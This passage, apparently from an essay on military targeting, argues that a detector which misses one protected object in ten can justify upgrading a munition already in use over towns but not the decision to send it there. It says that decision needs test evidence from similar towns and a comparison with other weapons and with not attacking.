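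That calculation can justify adding the detector to a munition that a force is already flying over towns, but not sending the munition there, because the detector still misses one protected object in ten. To decide whether to send it, the officer needs evidence from tests in similar towns about everything the munition would hit, and he has to compare the result with using his other weapons and with not attacking.
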